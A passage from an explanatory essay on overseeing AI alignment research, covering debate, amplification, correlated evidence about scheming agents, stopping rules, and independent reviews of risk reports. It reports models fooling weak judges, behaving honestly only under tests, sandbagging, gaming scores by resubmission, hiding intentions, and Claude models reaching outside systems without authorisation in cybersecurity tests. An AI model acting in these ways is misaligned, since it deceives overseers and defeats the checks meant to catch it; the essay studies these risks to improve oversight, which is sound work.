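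Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. Developers started with maths competitions, moved on to coding, and are now adding many other tasks. He thinks they do not need to cover every skill, because at some point the model should start to generalise.

He told Patel that he already saw substantial carry-over from tasks with verifiable answers to tasks without them. He put the chance of AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, but he thought that if it fell short, the gap might be in work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 support his confidence about verifiable tasks, but they are little evidence about hard-to-verify ones.

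Bowkis and colleagues agree that models do well on some fuzzy tasks, including writing, but they explain this differently. People recognise good writing when they read it, so developers can train models directly on human feedback. A model may therefore have learned to write from readers' preferences rather than from solving equations. Success on a task where human feedback is misleading would be better evidence that skills carry over from checkable tasks to fuzzy ones, but people would also struggle to recognise that success.

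### The honesty-test example

A developer could pick a checkable task that closely resembles the one it cares about, instead of relying on breadth. Bowkis and colleagues call the checkable task a training proxy and the one the developer cares about the true task. In their honesty example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training proxy is predicting the results of existing tests.

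To predict well across many models, the agent may have to learn what leads a model to lie. It would need the same understanding to design a good experiment.

But this training proxy is only as good as the honesty tests behind it. Suppose some of the models recognise the tests and tell the truth only during them. An agent that predicts honest answers from these models will get full marks. Its training won't reward it for discovering that they lie at other times, which a good experiment should reveal.

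The agent's skill must also transfer from training to real work. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, because a developer can keep training the agent on the tasks it meets after deployment. The more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure how well the skill has transferred without a way to score the real task.

Researchers might get around this with a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what a model will do on tasks they can't score. Carlsmith thinks experiments on models' behaviour could teach researchers a lot about generalisation, even without tools for looking inside the models, provided the models are not scheming. Alternatively, researchers could find a slow, laborious way to judge performance on the true task, then use it on a small sample of the agent's work to check whether training on the easier proxy had worked.

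Bowkis and colleagues suggest training models on several proxies, then comparing how well each model handles research problems that people solved after its training data ended. Older models would be useful because more research has appeared since their training. The comparison would show which proxies had worked on past problems, but someone would still have to judge whether the same proxies would work for assessing a more capable successor. Tasks can differ more than they seem to. Anthropic's weak-to-strong methods, for instance, worked less well on code than on maths.

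### How debate works

Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight in 2018. A basic version has four steps:

1. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question.
2. They take turns making arguments and pointing out flaws in each other's.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which side is right.
4. The developer rewards the winner, so both systems learn to argue more convincingly.

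The judge does not need to be able to answer the question alone. Suppose one system claims that a company's 300-page accounts are in order, and the other replies that the company has counted the same payment twice, on pages 40 and 212. The judge can settle the matter by reading those two pages. If every false answer has a flaw that an opponent can find and explain, honesty should be the winning strategy.

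Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support, finding that models argued more persuasively for positions they believed. That is encouraging when the model is right, but a model that believed something false would presumably have the same advantage in defending it.

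### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examined whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each question had two possible answers. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

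People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer. In earlier work on claims about COVID-19, debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser did not help overall, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not a good score on questions where guessing would get 50%. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also tested some people on a related question instead of the one debated. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the correction spreads to related beliefs.

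A debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. The experimenters rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies or length, or to exploit the judge's first impressions. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, which sometimes accused an innocent suspect.

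Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable. But a developer who rewards winning would select in a similar way, by reinforcing whatever style sways the judge.

### Debate with AI judges

People are too slow to judge every answer a model gives during training, so developers would probably rely on AI judges for most answers. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

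Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a plausible explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. Debate helped in the three where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation needs more testing, however, because it rests on only five pairings.

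A team at Google DeepMind went further and used debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a Gemini model learned to solve maths problems from the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned rewards by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

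Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy was only two points, but with debate, the model also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters most for tasks without known answers, where a developer cannot see accuracy falling and so does not know when to stop training.

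In early runs, the judge favoured longer arguments, so the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle flaw. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which may explain the difference.

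These experiments, all on questions with known answers, show that an opponent can make a weak judge harder to fool. They do not show that a judge could decide whether a more capable agent is scheming, since there may be a decisive fact that neither debater knows. Elasky and colleagues also cite work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the stronger system's lead grew.

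### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Debate uses an opponent to find the part of an answer that matters. Iterated amplification, also proposed in 2018, builds up an answer from smaller ones:

1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
2. AI assistants answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The developer trains a new model to give the combined answer directly.
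4. Copies of the new model become the assistants, and the person moves on to harder questions.

OpenAI described this as building a training signal from scratch, because the system can learn large tasks for which nobody has a direct measure of success. The new model will also learn any mistakes people made in splitting the question or combining the answers, and may pass them on to the next round.

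Recent evidence on amplification is mostly indirect. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026), an AI assistant split oversight tasks, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe, into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to a person. Groups of three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it.

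Despite that small gain, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that the AI system got wrong when working alone. These are the questions on which overseers are most valuable. The assistant often left people little to do, and on one set of questions it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show that the assistance caused the change. The comparison is also an imperfect test of amplification, in which a person would usually choose how to split the question.

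Better design can reduce this kind of deference. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time. They accepted its verdict when it was confident and sent the other cases to people, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the evidence the fact-checker had found, but not its verdict or reasoning, accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing them its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the fact-checker too much. Even the evidence stopped helping as people gained experience with the task, so a design that works at first may not keep working.

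Giving people more to investigate does not always improve their judgement. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), people checked an early GPT-4 model's answers to questions in subjects such as surgery and contract law. Some also received research questions written by the model to help them check its claims, but did no better than the others. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

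Recursive reward modelling, a third proposal from 2018, splits up the evaluation of a task. Developers train assistants on simple tasks that people can evaluate unaided. The assistants then help people evaluate a harder task. Developers use those evaluations to train a more capable system, which helps people evaluate the next task. For example, someone reviewing an alignment paper might have one assistant check the statistics and another look for missing comparisons.

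The idea assumes that judging an evaluation is easier than doing the original task. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this on exam questions. People answering school maths questions were right 66% of the time. Those who critiqued two earlier answers by comparing them were right 83% of the time, and those who then compared two of these critiques were right 91% of the time. Some of the improvement came from the extra work, but a vote among separate answers that took about as much total effort was right only 82% of the time, so the critiques themselves also helped.

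The pattern was weaker when people evaluated a more capable AI system on harder maths questions. Their accuracy was 44% unaided, 69% when they critiqued the system's answers, 70% when they judged its critiques, and 66% at the next level. This suggests that a level or two of critique can help, but gives little reason to expect that more levels would let people oversee a system far more capable than they are.

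### When some of the parts still need judgement

Splitting a safety assessment into parts produces some questions with clear answers that people can check, such as whether an experiment ran as described or whether a probe detected a flaw that researchers had planted in a model. But another question will be how much people can learn from that experiment about the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts may disagree about this too, while existing methods rely on one person being able to judge each part correctly.

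Splitting can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they may need to be much easier. Suppose a reviewer judging a whole argument is right 70% of the time. The argument has five parts, and misjudging any of them makes the overall judgement wrong. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time on each part and the mistakes are independent, all five judgements will be right only 59% of the time. The reviewer needs to be right more than 93% of the time on each part for splitting to be more accurate than judging the whole argument at once.

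Developers can also try to improve the remaining judgements directly. They could select and train the judges, require agents to point out the most important decisions, or use the Delphi method, in which experts give their views separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their views. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to be enough.

More judges do not help much if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every three-member panel from five AI judges, and the best panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Discussion can make a panel worse. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

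AI judges from different companies may also make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how much judges' errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both judges fail on exactly the same questions. Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people and models scored 0.41. A person may therefore add more to a model's judgement than an equally accurate second model would.

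### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Research papers can share mistakes, as judges can, which makes it hard to recombine the parts of a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers, which all rely on one theory of model behaviour, can also show what happens when agents add more evidence. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the next agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports one test. If the agent is not scheming, the test has an 80% chance of a favourable result, and if it is scheming, the chance is 40%. A favourable result is thus twice as likely from an agent that is not scheming, so it halves the odds of scheming. If all ten results are favourable and the tests are independent,

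P(scheming | ten favourable results) = 0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 1/1,025

or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each test has an 80% chance of a favourable result whether or not the agent is scheming, so the results reveal nothing. The probability of seeing ten favourable results from a scheming agent is then

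0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰

instead of 0.4¹⁰. Putting this into the first formula gives a 9.2% chance that the agent is scheming, more than 90 times the earlier figure.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

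The chance of scheming never falls below 9.1%, however many papers of this kind the agents write. This is because more papers can rule out a scheming agent only if the assumption is true, and they don't reduce the chance that it is false.

The final estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much the assessor trusts the assumption. If the assessor thinks it has a 1% chance of being false, the estimated chance of scheming after the ten papers is 1.1%. If they think it has a 20% chance, the estimate is about 17%. Someone could verify every result in the ten papers and still be badly wrong about the agent because they misjudged this assumption.

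Evidence that rests on a different assumption helps much more than further evidence that rests on the same one. An eleventh paper of the same strength that did not rely on the shared assumption would lower the estimated chance of scheming from 9.2% to 4.8%. If five of the original ten papers had relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the ten papers would have lowered the estimate to about 1.6%.

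Real research has many such connections. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents may share weights, training data and reward models, reviewers may share biases, and papers may share methods. The connections can also change. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, the arguments in all the papers that assumed agents couldn't do this will fail at the same time.

Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal that their errors are correlated. Suppose that either exactly one of three methods fails or all three do, and that these four outcomes are equally likely. Each method then fails half the time, and any two look independent. But all three fail together 25% of the time, twice as often as they would if they were fully independent.

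Simon warned that a designer who solves a problem in parts may neglect the connections between them. The departments designing the battleship discovered many of these connections when their requirements clashed. But papers that share a false assumption may reach consistent conclusions, which an assessor could easily mistake for confirmation.

### Mapping and condensing the evidence

Engineers who write safety cases can describe such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point represents a claim or result and arrows show which ones affect the probability of others. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to use these networks in safety cases. For the ten papers, the network would include a point for the shared assumption, with an arrow to each result. A computer could then calculate the 9.2% figure and update it whenever someone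 changed an estimate.

Such a network makes assumptions visible, so reviewers can see when ten results depend on one theory and ask for a different kind of evidence. But the network includes only the connections someone has thought of, and its probabilities are still judgements. It can also become very large. If a result depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions, a full description needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations, unless the assessor makes simplifying assumptions.

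Another approach is to give people less evidence to combine. An agent could select the most important papers from a large collection, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having the agent produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection has established. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The first agent would score higher when those predictions were more accurate.

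This would turn part of a fuzzy task into a crisp one, and people could examine a few studies much more carefully than a few thousand. But the score measures how faithfully the new studies represent the collection, not whether the collection is right. If the ten papers share a false assumption, a study that reproduces their conclusions perfectly will rest on it too. The estimated chance of scheming would still be 9.2%, though the assessor might notice the assumption more easily in one study than in ten.

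Combining human and AI judgements should help if they fail in different ways, but it is hard to know which to trust in a particular case. In Shi and colleagues' study, people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78% of the time. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human and AI judges, even the best selection rule for each did slightly worse on average than the better judge alone. Jain and colleagues did better because their fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. An agent assessing its successor might have no comparable record to show how far its confidence can be trusted.

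Researchers can test a method for combining evidence by trying it on problems that experts can solve and other people cannot. For example, non-experts could use the method to estimate the probability of a diagnosis from several medical tests, some of which relied on the same faulty equipment. Experts who knew about the fault could then score the estimates. A method that failed this test would be a poor choice for a safety assessment, but one that passed might still miss connections that no expert knew about.

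AI agents could run many of these experiments, but they cannot easily take over the whole search for better oversight. Anthropic lists scalable oversight itself among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could look for a form of debate that makes judges more accurate on maths problems, since the judges' scores would show whether it worked. People would still have to decide whether to trust the same method on questions that have no answer key.

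## When to stop, and who checks the automated researchers

A developer that has no known answers to check results against still has to decide when the research is finished. It has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to deploy the next system, or to let agents take over more of the research. The research itself can't settle either question, because researchers could always run another audit and might find something new.

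An economist might suggest continuing for as long as the research is worth more than it costs. Suppose another month of work would lower the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, the catastrophe would do harm H, and a month's delay would cost C. The developer should keep going while

Δp × H > C

But nobody knows Δp in advance, because it depends on what the researchers would find. The rule's answer also depends on how much of the harm the decision-maker expects to bear. If the month's work would lower the probability by one in a thousand and the harm would be $1 trillion, the work is worth $1 billion to society, which justifies a delay costing $300 million. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would value the same work at $100 million, so it would deploy without waiting.

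Stopping when the tests come out well is unreliable if the developer can keep trying. If a flawed system has a 20% chance of passing each audit, and the developer's changes after each failure leave the flaw in place, the system has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five audits. Some of Anthropic's agents did something similar when they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A developer could do this in good faith, believing that each round of changes had helped. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding before testing how many audits to run and which results would prevent deployment.

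Even then, someone has to judge whether a system has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

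### What ends the work in practice

Rittel and Webber's planners stopped when they ran out of time, money or patience. AI developers also face pressure from rivals. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. This is an insider's account of the incentives, and it does not establish that any particular system was released too early.

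Anthropic's written policy has become less strict about stopping. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, of the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models. Calvin objects that this version dropped commitments to slow or stop on its own if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can do much more to raise standards across the industry if it stays at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but it makes competition part of the decision, so evidence of safety that would be too weak for a company without rivals to continue might be enough for one with a rival close behind.

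Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. They slowed it after a wave of incidents involving misaligned models. An incident gives a company a clear reason to pause but no way to decide when to resume. Incidents also don't help with a misaligned model that has not yet done anything alarming.

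### How far trial and error reaches

Developers can reply that they do not have to risk everything on one decision. They can try their methods on weaker models, give a new agent to a few people with limited permissions, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

Some recent failures fit this description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet, so the intrusions were real. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and learned from the incidents by studying what the models had done and improving its tests.

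METR has also relied on evidence that arrived after a model's release. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR found the company's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable when a model can't do catastrophic harm, but a more dangerous model might do that harm before the evidence arrives.

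A successful trial can also rule out less than people expect. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious incident. If every task carries the same risk, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An agent that then did 10 million tasks a year could still cause up to about 3,000 serious incidents annually. The calculation does not apply to a scheming agent that is waiting for a better opportunity.

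Bowkis and colleagues think people can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models that are weaker than humans. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because they write down what they intend to do or take obviously deceptive actions. Trial and error will keep working as long as each new agent reveals its misalignment in these ways. It will become much less reliable if an agent learns to hide its intentions, and the developer may not notice when that happens.

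Restricting an automated researcher to the company's own staff is also less cautious than it sounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. An agent that does alignment research may work directly on the training and testing of its successor. The developer therefore needs enough evidence to trust the agent before it starts work, which could be long before any public release.

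The same report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also has a separate assessment for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms slightly across many tasks. A developer could remove a sandbagging agent's permissions in minutes, but by then its results might have influenced dozens of other experiments. There might also be no single bad act to prompt the removal. To reverse the delegation fully, people would have to work out which conclusions depended on the agent and redo that research. This would be easier if the developer had recorded which agent produced each result and still employed enough people who could do the work themselves.

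### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is a real example of an overall safety assessment. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. The claim about unnoticed misalignment is based partly on experience with earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which would make this experience a poorer guide. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

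Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

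Two assessors can agree on how risky today's model is for different reasons, and those reasons can lead them to very different conclusions about the next model. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the chance that a model is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model of its ability would cause a catastrophe.

| | Chance of misalignment | Chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe | Risk now | Risk if the next model raises the second chance to 50% |
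|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Assessor B | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Both assessors would approve the current model if the limit were 1%, but only A would approve its successor. A developer that recorded only their final ratings would not discover the disagreement until it had a more dangerous model. Assessors should therefore also record why they think the risk is low and what change in the model would make them reconsider.

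Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they criticize only the case made there, and Anthropic may have had better evidence elsewhere. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review appeared three months after the mid-July date that the report covers, so it could influence later decisions but came too late to inform the company's first use of those models.

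METR had raised similar concerns in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, given that the model might recognise them. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of the model. It thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Bowkis and colleagues had cited a survey like this as a possible implicit safety assessment.

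Better access helps with some of these problems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain how to combine it. The assessment studied the speed of research rather than alignment, but it shows that giving outsiders the evidence does not guarantee that anyone will know what to conclude from it.

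### Matching oversight to the work

When agents are trying to improve a score, people can agree on most of the checks before the work starts. They can set the metric, the budget and the number of attempts, and keep some test data hidden. Agents can also freeze their write-ups before seeing results, as Chen and colleagues required. Other researchers should then rerun a random sample of the work and inspect the highest scores with extra care, because cheating is most likely to have raised those. The end of the budget is a workable stopping point for this kind of project, but reaching it does not show that the underlying problem is solved.

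Researchers judging what a set of experiments implies about the next agent have no hidden answer to check their judgment against. A panel of experts can help if its members write down their estimates and reasons before discussing them. The panel should also keep its disagreements on record. Suppose five experts put the chance that an agent is scheming at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 30%. The median is 2% and the average is about 7%, but neither figure shows that one expert may have noticed something important. The developer could require a written answer to that expert's argument before deployment. If the agent later misbehaved, people could check the record to see whose reasoning had held up.

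Experimenters can test a review process on research problems that people have already solved. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving teams of non-experts and agents a problem that researchers solved after the agents' training data ended. Experimenters would vary how the teams divided and reviewed their work, then see which arrangements most often led to the right answer. This would be better evidence than asking reviewers whether the agents helped, but the test can include only solved problems.

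Legislatures, regulators and other institutions that the people affected can influence should decide contested aims, such as how much risk a company may impose on others. Cotra points out that scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control over AI, but have much less to gain than employees do from moving fast. She expects that including them would lead to standards that balance safety and speed very differently, and thinks those standards should eventually apply to the whole industry internationally.

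Companies also try to influence who gets to decide. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thought it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block an AI system. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

A single project may need all of these forms of oversight. If agents audit a model for deception, a program can count the suspicious answers, and a panel can judge whether the same audit would catch deception by a more capable model. Someone with public authority should then decide how much deception is acceptable in a product that millions of people use.

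### How much can people review?

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models did, for further cybersecurity incidents and found three. The AI agent that conducted the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

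The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 153,000 hours to review the 9.2 million, or roughly 77 years of full-time work.

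People therefore need AI systems to do much of the reviewing, but this exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's advice. In the study by Shi and colleagues, for instance, people with AI help were less accurate on the questions the AI system got wrong, though the help may not have been the cause.

Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review might reveal a gap in the argument that the human authors missed, but it would be a poor check on an error that came from Claude's own training.

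Reviewers can protect some of their independence by recording their own judgement before they see an agent's verdict. They can also examine a random sample thoroughly instead of skimming everything. If 2% of an agent's papers contain a serious error, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if reviewers recognise only a tenth of such errors, the chance that they find one falls to about 26%, so a clean sample is reassuring only if the reviewers are good at finding errors.

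Developers could measure this by regularly planting errors in the work that reviewers receive. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also find 30 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 50, and the reviewers missed 20. If genuine errors are only half as easy to spot, there were about 100, and they missed 70. The estimate is rough, but developers could use it to tell whether reviewers were getting worse as the volume of research grew.

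It also suggests a limit on delegation. A developer could stop giving agents more work whenever the share of planted errors that reviewers catch falls below a preset level. Much of the output would then have to wait, which would remove some of the speed that made automation attractive. A company under competitive pressure may find this rule hard to keep.

### What outside auditors can check

Outsiders are beginning to do more of the checking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese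 news site. Six people would need about 13 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. By the same date they are to announce how they will introduce controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas and prevent unexpected access to computer systems. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for these controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

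An auditor with good access could check whether a company ran the tests it described, kept test data hidden from its agents and completed its safety review before using a new model. The auditor could also plant misbehaviour to see whether the company's monitors caught it, and might find simple mistakes, such as the miscounted survey response. These checks would make it harder for a company to present careless work as a sound assessment.

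An auditor could not directly test whether the next system was scheming, because it would face the same shortage of reliable tests as the developer. It would also lack an agreed standard to audit against. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

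Cotra would therefore prefer outside investigators to spend more time producing evidence. They would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that worked, and outside scientists could judge the conclusions. Publication would also help people tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one.

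Confidentiality makes this difficult. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely in its October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, since faster progress elsewhere could also be dangerous, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its findings.

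Auditors also need to be expert and independent. Anthropic says its evaluators should understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Many people with the necessary experience have worked at the companies. Benton, for example, planned to join METR after leaving Anthropic. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may also share some of their old colleagues' assumptions, so an audit team would benefit from members with other backgrounds.

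None of the new deadlines requires a company to wait for an auditor's conclusions. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire its auditor on time and still deploy its next system before the auditor reports.
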